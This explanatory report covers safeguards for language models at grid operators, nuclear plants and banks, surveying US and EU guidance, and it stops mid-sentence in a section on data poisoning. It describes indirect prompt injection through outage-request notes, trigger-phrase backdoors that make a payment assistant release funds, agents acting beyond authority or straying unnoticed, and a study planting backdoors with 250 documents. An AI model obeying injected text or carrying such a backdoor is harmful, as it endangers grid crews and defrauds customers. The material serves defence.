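# Guardrails and data controls for language models in critical infrastructure and finance

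## How language models are used in utilities and banks

A language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of text, that produces text in reply to a written request (a prompt). ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the best-known product of this kind. Since then, grid operators, power plants and banks have begun connecting language models to their own records so that staff can search old procedures in plain English or get a first draft of an analysis. Some firms also let a model trigger actions in other software, such as opening a case file or holding a payment.

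Mistakes at utilities and banks can do serious harm. Taking a transmission line out of service on the wrong day may leave the grid short of capacity, and a bank may never recover money it releases to a thief. Operators therefore put safeguards around the model, most of which are guardrails or data controls. A guardrail is any technical limit on what goes into a model, what comes out or what it can do. A data control is any rule or mechanism that governs which data a model learns from, retrieves, sees or discloses. Many safeguards are both. For example, a rule that stops a clerk's question from retrieving another customer's records limits what goes into the model and governs which data it sees.

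### Where an answer comes from

Developers train a language model on text by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The trained model mostly stores patterns from that text rather than the text itself, so it cannot reliably identify the source document for a given sentence. It generates an answer one fragment at a time, selecting each from a range of likely continuations. Engineers usually leave some randomness in this selection, so the same question can get different answers.

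Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as ten years of a company's outage records. It is a good way to teach the model the company's vocabulary. But because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, a company can't later remove one bad record as it would delete a file. The reliable fix is to return to a clean copy of the model and train it again without that record.

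Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with documents without changing the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, software looks up documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. If someone corrects a procedure in the morning and the search index includes the change, answers that afternoon can use the correction.

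Many systems find relevant passages with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The model converts the question in the same way. A common score for each passage is the cosine of the angle between the question's list, *q*, and the passage's list, *d*, which is (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|). The system adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt. Because the score measures only similarity of meaning, a cancelled procedure can score as high as the one that replaced it, and a forged note can score as high as a real one.

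Models also produce statements that sound right and are false, a fault known as hallucination. Retrieval helps, because the model has source text to work from and the reader can check it, but the help depends on what the search turned up. Richard Klafter is head of engineering at Atomic Canyon, a start-up that builds document search for nuclear plants. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* he put it bluntly: "The wrong content causes LLMs to hallucinate." (LLM stands for large language model.)

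An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take steps such as querying a database or starting a payment. In each round, the model outputs the name of a tool and the values to give it, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt for the next round.

### In utilities

Power companies run two sets of computers and networks. One handles email, billing and documents. The other, called operational technology (OT), monitors or controls physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and switches. Engineers commonly describe both with the Purdue model, which sorts devices into levels. Level 0 contains sensors and actuators, and level 1 contains the local controllers that regulate a single process. Level 2 contains the screens and supervisory systems operators use to watch that process. Level 3 contains site-wide systems, including databases of past readings,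 and levels 4 and 5 contain the company's business networks.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, typically places language models at the top levels, 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It typically places predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3. The agencies encourage operators to push data out of the operational technology (OT) network so that the AI system doesn't need a standing connection into it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

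The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs the grid for most of the state, is trying out Genie, an assistant for planned maintenance built by the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). The ISO's staff handle hundreds of outages a day. Many are requests from companies to take a line or a generator out of service, and someone has to check each request against procedures, other outages and simulations. According to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the ISO wants Genie to flag anomalies in new requests, identify the affected parts of the grid and recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past events. An operator could type "Show maintenance request that could limit Path 66 tomorrow" (Path 66 is a group of lines between California and Oregon) and get an answer with references to past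 requests and procedures.

Genie is a set of agents, each with a narrow job. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, one agent extracts keywords from each request, including its free-form notes, and another searches for similar past outages. Others write nightly summaries. OATI tailored the underlying models using the ISO's historical outages, internal dictionary and operating procedures, so Genie depends on both training data and retrieved documents. It runs in OATI's data centres, which already held the ISO's data.

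California ISO says its AI tool for managing power outages only makes advisory suggestions, and operators keep the final decision. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur described the tool more ambitiously, telling Latitude Media that California would be the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI". In July 2025 staff were still testing four agents one by one, with integration into the outage software planned for December. California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* still refers to a pilot project. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that by 2026 the ISO had enough experience to join a panel on field use at an engineering conference in Montreal.

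Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear plant, is further along with a simpler tool. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced in November 2024 that it would install Atomic Canyon's Neutron Enterprise, which Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) described as the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The plant's databases hold about 2 billion pages, and PG&E's Maureen Zawalick estimated that staff probably spend 15,000 hours a year searching them. Off-the-shelf models had handled nuclear jargon poorly, so Atomic Canyon trained its own embedding models on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public archive of about 53 million pages.

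PG&E introduced the tool in stages. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that the first users were searching only public regulatory documents in April 2025, and that the plant's internal documents would be added later that year. The software runs on processors at the plant, without cloud access, to keep sensitive files on site. Its short summaries can be wrong, but they do not change the underlying documents, and workers who do not find what they need can still search the old way. Regular use began in August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026). A consultant to the plant's independent safety committee saw the tool demonstrated that December and reported that people still made the decisions. He found no significant safety concern but advised the committee to review PG&E's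 plans frequently.

Neither tool operates equipment, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. The Purdue level describes where software runs, but people can use its output at other levels. If an operator reads a wrong summary on the business network and acts on it in the control room, the error can affect equipment, and a firewall will not prevent that.

### In banks

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 203 were fintechs (technology-led financial companies) and 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. About 71% were adopting generative AI, which includes language models, and 52% reported actively adopting agentic AI.

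The second figure, 52%, has been widely repeated, including by Reuters (2026) when the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for the financial system, called in June 2026 for tighter controls on AI agents. But it combines the 29% of firms running pilots with the 23% that placed themselves at a more mature stage. Cambridge Judge Business School's own summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the whole 52% as "already experimenting", which seems the safer reading.

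There are other reasons to treat the figure with caution. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to respond. More than a third had 50 or fewer employees. Fintechs reported adopting agentic AI more often than traditional institutions did (57% against 45%). Over half of the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, which suggests that many of their agents are features of packaged products. The headline figure also does not distinguish agents that look up case files from agents that move money, which is the main distinction that matters for safety.

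Reuters lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as existing uses of agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 75% of firms were at least piloting AI for software engineering, 74% for customer support and 57% for fraud detection, though these figures cover all types of AI. In the same survey, 63% of firms ran internal workflows on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from outside suppliers, so most firms surveyed had no say in the text used for those models' initial training.

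### Two invented assistants

Two invented systems, each a little more specific than the public accounts of real ones, show where the safeguards go.

The outage-planning assistant belongs to a grid operator. It reads outage requests (including notes that outside companies type into them), past outage records, operating procedures and a nightly copy of network data that the OT side pushes out. For each request, it recommends that the outage coordinator approve it, reschedule it or send it back for correction, and it lists the documents behind the recommendation. It is allowed to attach a flag and a draft comment to the request but not to approve anything, and it has no connection to the control system.

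The payment-investigation assistant helps a bank's investigators deal with payments that have gone astray or look fraudulent. It reads payment records, the account histories of the customers involved, the bank's procedures, and emails and attachments from customers and other banks. It then recommends releasing the payment, returning it or passing the case to a specialist. It has more freedom to act than the outage assistant. It may open and update a case, hold a payment for up to 24 hours and prepare a refund, but an investigator must approve the refund before any money moves. The FSB's proposals also include human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size.

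### The path of one question

Suppose the outage coordinator signs in and types, "Does tomorrow's request for the Eastfield transformer clash with anything?" Her question goes first to the application, which is ordinary software rather than a language model. The application has a record of who she is and what her job allows her to see. It starts to assemble the prompt from standing instructions that the grid operator's staff wrote ("cite the procedure for every recommendation"), the earlier conversation and her new question.

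In the next step, retrieval, the application searches the procedures and past outages and adds the best-scoring passages to the prompt, along with the Eastfield request and its notes. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. Labels may mark which parts are instructions and which are documents, but the model receives the labels as text too. Much of the trouble with outside documents arises because nothing guarantees that the model will treat them differently from instructions.

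Suppose the model first outputs a tool request to search the outage calendar for tomorrow in the east region. A filter, which may be a list of rules or a second model, checks this output. The application then either refuses the request or runs the search through an account set up for this purpose, so the model never accesses the calendar directly. The application adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes that a neighbouring line is out until noon and recommends moving the work to the afternoon. The filter checks this answer before it appears on the coordinator's screen, and a log records each step.

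Data enters at nearly every point on this path, and each point has room for a safeguard.

| Point | Data that enters | Safeguards that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Before any question | Training text, fine-tuning records | Vetting of data and suppliers, tests before release |
| User | The question, pasted text, attachments | Sign-in, rules on permitted uses |
| Application | The user's identity and role, earlier conversation | Permission checks, limits on the number of requests |
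| Prompt | Standing instructions | Control over who may edit them, filter on incoming text |
| Retrieval | Procedures, past records, notes from outsiders | Vetting before a document joins the index, search restricted to what the user may read |
| Model | Nothing new, unless the supplier changes the version | A fixed and tested version |
| Filter | Its own rules and examples | Checks for secrets, forbidden content or unsupported claims |
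| Tool call | Results from databases and other software | A narrow account, limits on size and number of actions, human approval |
| Log | A copy of everything above | Monitoring, alerts, restricted access to the log itself |

How many of these safeguards a system needs depends on the harm it could do, which regulators try to capture by sorting uses into risk tiers. The payment assistant goes through the same steps, but it takes in far more text from strangers, and its tool calls can change things that matter to a customer within seconds.

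### Error, manipulation and excess authority

Suppose the Eastfield work goes ahead in the morning after all, while the neighbouring line is still out, and a third line overloads. The incident could have three quite different causes involving the assistant, and each needs a different fix.

The error may have occurred without any tampering. The search may have returned last year's procedure, or the model may have misread a date and written a confidently worded paragraph based on it. Better documents and tests on past requests with known answers reduce such errors, and a coordinator who opens the cited procedure will catch some of the rest.

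The data may have been manipulated. A contractor who wanted the morning slot could have typed into the notes field that engineering had already cleared all conflicts and that the assistant should recommend approval. If the model follows that line as if the coordinator had written it, the grid operator has suffered an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. An attacker might also plant false records that a model later learns from or retrieves, which is data poisoning. Tests on ordinary requests are a weak defence against either attack, because the attacker chooses a case that the tests left out.

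The assistant may instead have had too much authority. Its job was to draft comments, but its account could also approve requests, perhaps because whoever set it up reused an existing account. In that case, one wrong output became an approved outage without a person checking it. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. This works even when no one knows in advance why the output will be wrong. The FSB has a similar worry about agents. Reuters reported that the board warned they could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly.

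Real incidents can mix the three. For example, a fraudster might send a bank a forged letter asking for a refund to a new account, and the payment assistant might accept it. If the assistant's account can send money, the bank loses the money, but if it can only prepare refunds, the outcome depends on how carefully an investigator reads the draft. To find out afterwards what went wrong, the bank needs a log of the retrieved passages and tool calls as well as the final answer, because the answer alone may not show whether the letter was forged or the assistant misread a real one.

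## Which uses regulators permit and how they rank them

Regulators usually assess a particular use of a language model, meaning the model together with the data it reads and the actions it can take, rather than approving or forbidding the model itself. The same model may need little more than a staff policy when it tidies meeting notes, but many more safeguards when it can release payments. Operators therefore classify the use before choosing safeguards.

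In the United States, almost every document that sorts AI uses into classes is advisory. The binding rules apply to the activity itself. For example, a bank that gives a rejected borrower the wrong reasons can break fair-lending law whether a clerk or a language model wrote the letter. The European Union, by contrast, wrote a classification of AI uses into law.

### Power plants and grids

The December 2025 operational technology (OT) guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is not binding. The agencies "encourage" infrastructure owners and operators to follow it.

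CISA and its partners want owners to check whether an established tool would do the job before assessing how risky an AI use is. In their hypothetical example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth and requires false alarms to be rare enough that operators do not tire of them. A grid operator could do the same for the outage-planning assistant, for example by deciding in advance how many of the known conflicts in last year's requests it must catch.

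The agencies give examples for each Purdue level. At level 1, a controller may run a small pre-trained model that spots anomalies or balances loads. At level 2, models look for early signs of equipment trouble, and at level 3 they predict maintenance needs and may recommend actions to operators. The agencies mention language models and agents only in their examples for the business networks above level 3.

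These are typical and possible uses, not a list of permitted ones. An operator could put a language model on a level 2 screen without breaking a rule, though this would be unusual. Suppliers may make that choice before the operator does, since some OT devices now come with AI built in. The agencies advise buyers to demand details of such features and control over when to switch them off.

The closest the agencies come to a prohibition is a sentence against using language models to make safety decisions. Safety here means physical safety around equipment that can harm people or property, and the guidance treats cybersecurity separately. The sentence refers only to making decisions, so its wording does not cover a model that drafts advice for an engineer. The agencies still worry about that case, and they warn in the same entry that false information can mislead decision-makers and result in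 unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and halted production.

The outage-planning assistant looks acceptable by these standards because it works on data that the OT side pushes out and leaves approval to the coordinator. It would probably no longer be acceptable if the grid operator let it approve the Eastfield outage without the coordinator, because an overloaded line can damage equipment and endanger crews.

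Other bodies have binding powers over the same companies, though not powers designed for language models. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and a US company that breaks them can face fines. Its cybersecurity standards rank computer systems as high, medium or low impact, based on how much harm the grid would suffer if someone disabled or misused them. The core definition covers devices whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An assistant that comments on tomorrow's outage requests probably falls outside it, while one that feeds a control-room display could well fall inside.

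The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also starts from existing law. A plant that changes its safety equipment has to meet the conditions of its licence, whatever software the change involves. The NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 adds a scale of autonomy. The agency uses the scale for its own planning, and it places no duties on plants. At level 1, AI assists a person who decides, and at level 2 it contributes more to that person's decision. At level 3, AI decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides without human intervention. The document search at Diablo Canyon seems to belong at level 1.

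The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes technical standards, began work in April 2026 on a critical-infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework. A profile adapts the framework to one sector or type of use. Both the framework and its profiles are voluntary.

### The April 2026 guidance for US banks

US bank regulators had a method for ranking models long before ChatGPT. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. Model risk is the chance that a bank loses money or misjudges its position because it relied on a wrong or misused calculation. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance with new text, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk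 Management* (2026). They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance ranks a model by its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with complexity, the number of assumptions and poor input data. Materiality depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model's output and what the output is used for. A model that helps the bank manage its financial risks or satisfy a regulator generally needs closer oversight than one that does neither. For a model of low materiality, the bank may only need to record that it exists and watch for changes in its performance or use. The scheme doesn't cover models that act on their own output, because the agencies had in mind models that produce numbers for people to use.

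The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that sent the guidance to national banks, repeats the exclusion among its highlights. According to the footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, so it applies to a statistical model that scores payments for fraud but not to the payment-investigation assistant that reads the score and holds the money.

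Even without the footnote, banks could have argued that some language models were not covered. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and a paragraph of advice is not obviously an estimate.

### The dispute over the exclusion

Bankers had asked for looser guidance. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025), the American Bankers Association told the White House in October 2025 that existing rules already covered nearly all the risks of AI, and gave the agencies' guidance on model risk as an example. It also wanted the agencies to update that guidance, which predated the technology. Six months later the agencies removed generative and agentic AI from the guidance, which weakens the claim that existing rules covered those risks.

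The complaint about rigidity had some basis. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the 2011 guidance led banks to spend heavily on documentation and periodic validation (independent checks that a model works). Industry feedback and OCC comments suggested that the guidance had come to be applied more strictly than the agencies intended, especially at community banks.

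*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 opinion piece in American Banker, makes a more technical case for flexibility. A bank can test a credit model thoroughly before use because the model takes defined inputs and applies a documented method. Full validation of a language model before deployment is "nearly impossible", the piece argues, because the supplier may update the model at any time and employees keep finding new uses for it. Delay is also risky, because criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software while the bank's own defensive tool is still being validated under rules suited to a loan-loss model.

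This is a good argument against relying on a single test before launch, but a weaker one for leaving language models out of the guidance. The April text already lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. It also covers monitoring after launch and comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, both of which suit a system that keeps changing.

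The critics mostly accept that the old guidance suited language models badly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion piece, objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner and an independent validator. Several agents may now work on one case, each using the previous one's output, and the April guidance leaves it unclear who is responsible for an error passed from one agent to the next. The piece also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Bankers therefore have reason to doubt that a document called guidance will stay optional in practice.

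Events over the summer partly supported both camps. Weeks after the exclusion, the OCC's spring risk report listed data poisoning and a lack of explainability among the governance challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The three agencies also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, which often precedes new guidance. By June, regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters.

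By October, the questions had become specific. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), another Reuters report, cites unnamed people who said the three agencies wanted to know what limits banks placed on agents, whether banks could audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down. In September, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already had tools for this.

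Language models were still supervised despite the exclusion, because examiners kept their powers and used them. But banks had no published account of how federal examiners would judge the answers, which is a real gap for a bank deciding in July, for example, how much testing its payment agent needed.

### The OCC's examiner framework

On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) published Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence" (SI). US agencies have used that term in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of 29 September 2026, and it does not imply greater capability. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC disclosed it had prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI".

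The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements. It applies to examinations of national banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Its wording is permissive throughout, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out how often the agency writes that a bank "may" or "could" do something. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so they should handle a wrong answer about a fee, for example, as a consumer-protection problem.

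The OCC groups 16 components under six pillars:

- **Purpose** covers what the system may do, who may use it and which data it may read. The OCC suggests boundaries that someone can test. "May hold a payment for up to 24 hours" would pass, and "assists investigators" would not.
- **Risk** covers the consequences of each use if it fails, which is where the tiers come in.
- **Control** covers the safeguards themselves, including human review, data governance, privacy and cybersecurity.
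- **Oversight** covers who monitors the system, who answers for it and what reaches the board.
- **Resilience** covers detecting failures and recovering from them, including the awkward case of an agent that keeps running normally while doing the wrong thing.
- **Assurance** covers evidence that the controls work, such as test results, audits and records.

Under the purpose pillar, an action outside the approved purpose can count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If the payment-investigation assistant froze a customer's card and the fraud turned out to be real, examiners could still object because nobody had authorised it to freeze cards.

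Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may consider when placing a use in a tier: the consequences of the decision, how easily it can be reversed, the impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how far people can explain its output, and its provenance. Provenance includes whether the bank built the model or relies on a supplier.

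The list omits technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This departs from the April guidance, under which complexity adds to a model's inherent risk.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the four tiers, here in slightly plainer words:

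| Tier | Typical profile | OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; little or no way to undo the action; high impact on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, market access |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; people monitor it and can step in; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent initiates to customers, resolving money-laundering alerts, help with code that changes internal systems or data access |
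| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, research with an agent's help |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools, general coding help, general questions from staff |

Coding help appears in both tier 2 and tier 4. A tool that suggests a spreadsheet formula is low risk, but the same tool becomes high risk when it helps change who can read customer accounts. Crowell & Moring conclude that a bank should classify a tool by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, regardless of what the supplier calls it.

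The tiers are illustrative. According to the National Law Review, the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to a tier. This lets banks use their own judgement, but they might also choose the tier that suits them. Two banks could place the same agent in different tiers, and the framework includes no calculation to show which was wrong.

### The two assistants in the OCC's tiers

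The payment-investigation assistant probably belongs in tier 2. It places holds without prior approval, which is direct action. An investigator can lift a hold later, but that does not undo the loss to a customer whose house purchase has already fallen through. The refund alone looks more like tier 3, since no money moves until an investigator approves it. But even if the assistant could not place holds, it would fit tier 3 poorly, because it reads customers' full account histories and tier 3 assumes limited data sensitivity.

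Small changes could move this use into tier 1. The assistant currently only recommends releasing a payment. The OCC lists releasing a fraud hold as an example of a critical use, so letting the assistant do this without an investigator would move the use into tier 1, even with the same model. The bank should also check what happens when a 24-hour hold runs out. If the payment then goes through automatically, the bank has in effect automated the release, because nobody has reviewed the case.

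The OCC does not oversee the outage-planning assistant, but the same factors work for it. They suggest tier 3, because the assistant supports a decision that a coordinator must approve, and anyone can delete a flag or a draft comment.

The lower tier may be wrong for this assistant for two reasons. First, it reads sensitive material. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams and similar engineering records are highly useful to attackers and keep their value for years. Second, coordinators at a grid operator with hundreds of outage requests a day may come to accept the assistant's recommendations out of habit, and it would then weigh heavily in the decision, as in tier 2. The operator can check for this by counting how often coordinators disagree with the assistant, and should probably do so before settling on the lower tier.

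### How far the framework answers the criticism

The OCC's framework directly addresses the subject that the April guidance left out. The OCC contemplates an inventory that links each use to an owner, a supplier and a set of permissions, which partly addresses the complaint that nobody has to be accountable for an agent. It also recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with a new prompt or a supplier's update. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the threats the framework names include prompt injection and the poisoning of data and models.

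The April exclusion still stands because the OCC did not extend the model-risk guidance to language models. Mayer Brown describe the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to release a framework specific to AI, so banks under the Federal Reserve or the FDIC have no equivalent from their own federal supervisor. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued one for state examiners in September 2026. Banks deciding how much to test a tier 2 agent have considerations to weigh but no threshold to meet.

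Two days before the framework appeared, a new standard made it harder for examiners to issue formal criticism. Examiners can record a serious weakness as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must then correct. Crowell & Moring explain that under the standard, in force at the OCC and the FDIC since 2 November 2026, such a finding needs an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. Departing from the framework is not enough, so an examiner who thinks an agent has excessive permissions may raise the concern but cannot issue a formal finding on that ground alone.

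Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the regulators to withdraw the limits on examiners' criticism. She warns that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-related risks. The FDIC has meanwhile asked for comments on its technology examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The agency accepts that banks may need room to pilot new tools and asks how examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption.

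The OCC wrote a supervisory text for generative AI within seven months, so on balance the critics who said one was needed have prevailed. The text is optional for banks and sets no minimum, so those who wanted flexibility have kept most of what they asked for. Whether this is enough depends on how examiners use the text, which they have had only since November.

### Treasury and the Financial Stability Board

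The US Treasury's framework of February 2026 ranks whole institutions by their stage of AI adoption. Financial firms led its development and adapted NIST's general framework to their sector. FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* explains that a questionnaire sets the institution's stage, which helps determine which controls apply. The answers are subjective, and FTI advises firms in doubt to choose the more mature stage, because a firm that underrates its use of AI may miss essential controls.

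A bank's stage of AI adoption is a poor guide to how critical any single system is. A small bank with one AI product could rate itself a beginner even if that product releases payments on its own, a use the OCC would call critical. The questionnaire is more useful for finding AI that management has overlooked, such as features inside purchased software, but the bank still has to rank each use separately.

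Treasury's accompanying glossary of AI terms is also non-binding. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the glossary is optional and does not determine a term's legal meaning, but expects people to cite it as evidence of what counts as reasonable AI governance. Voluntary documents often gain influence this way, since a bank with no duty to follow one may still have to explain, after something goes wrong, why it did less than the document recommends.

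In October 2026, the FSB followed its June proposals on agents with twelve practices. It cannot impose them on banks, and national regulators decide whether to turn them into rules. The FSB dropped the idea of "synthetic employees". The phrase would have fit poorly with a ranking based on consequences, because it suggests a colleague with responsibilities rather than software with permissions.

### The EU AI Act

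The EU AI Act is binding, and companies that break its rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. An annex lists the high-risk uses. For infrastructure, it covers AI safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. For finance, it covers AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except AI used to detect financial fraud.

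The act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also design the systems to withstand attacks, including, where appropriate, through measures against data poisoning. These are legal duties, whereas similar passages in the American documents are suggestions.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

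Neither assistant clearly qualifies as high-risk. The act's preamble describes safety components as those that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the safety of people and property, and an assistant that comments on maintenance requests does so at most indirectly. The payment-investigation assistant does not score anyone's credit, and its power to hold a customer's money does not put it on the list of high-risk uses, though other EU rules on payments and on banks' technology still apply to it.

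For a bank that operates in both the US and the EU, an OCC examiner would rank an autonomous payment agent as critical but could not enforce the framework behind that ranking. EU law will attach enforceable duties to the same bank's consumer credit-scoring model, even if the model only advises a loan officer, but will not list the payment agent as high-risk.

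## Poisoned training data

Both the EU AI Act and the OCC's framework mention data poisoning, the planting of false data where a model will learn from it or retrieve it. An operator can delete a false document from a search index but not from a trained model, because training doesn't store the document as a separate record.

Some poisoning lowers the quality of a model's output on every subject. An attacker can do this by adding enough gibberish or wrongly labelled examples to the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the damage by comparing how well poisoned and clean models predict ordinary text. Operators have a fair chance of noticing the drop in quality, because the model's scores on their routine tests fall.

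An attacker can use poisoned training data to teach the model a falsehood, for example that a certain make of transformer can safely carry 150% of its rated load all day. The model then repeats the claim to anyone who asks about that transformer and answers other questions normally. A test reveals the problem only if it includes a question on that subject.

A backdoor is even harder to find. It is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present. A payment-investigation assistant with a backdoor might judge thousands of cases correctly but still recommend releasing any payment whose reference contains the attacker's phrase. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that backdoors leave a model's accuracy on clean inputs intact. Good test scores are therefore not evidence that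 a model has no backdoor.

### How many documents it takes

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a huge body of general text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning comes after it. In both stages, each batch of text shifts the model's parameters slightly, making the model more likely to predict the tokens (words or parts of words) in that batch.

A small number of documents can plant a backdoor in a model trained on billions of others, probably because the phrase that triggers it occurs nowhere else in the training data. Every passage containing the phrase then shifts the model's parameters in the same direction. A few planted passages make hardly any difference to how the model handles a common word, because millions of other passages containing that word shift the parameters in different directions.

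Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

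The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it straight after pretraining, whereas a more dangerous backdoor might need further training before it shows. To check whether the amount of clean text mattered, the team also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

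They then gave the models 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how unlikely each token is and is high for gibberish. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. Doubling the clean text did not protect the smaller models.

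### A fixed number against a fixed share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

An attack that needed a fixed share *s* would require *s* × *D* / *L* documents, which grows in proportion to the training data. The last column below gives this number for a share of 0.1%, using the same document length.

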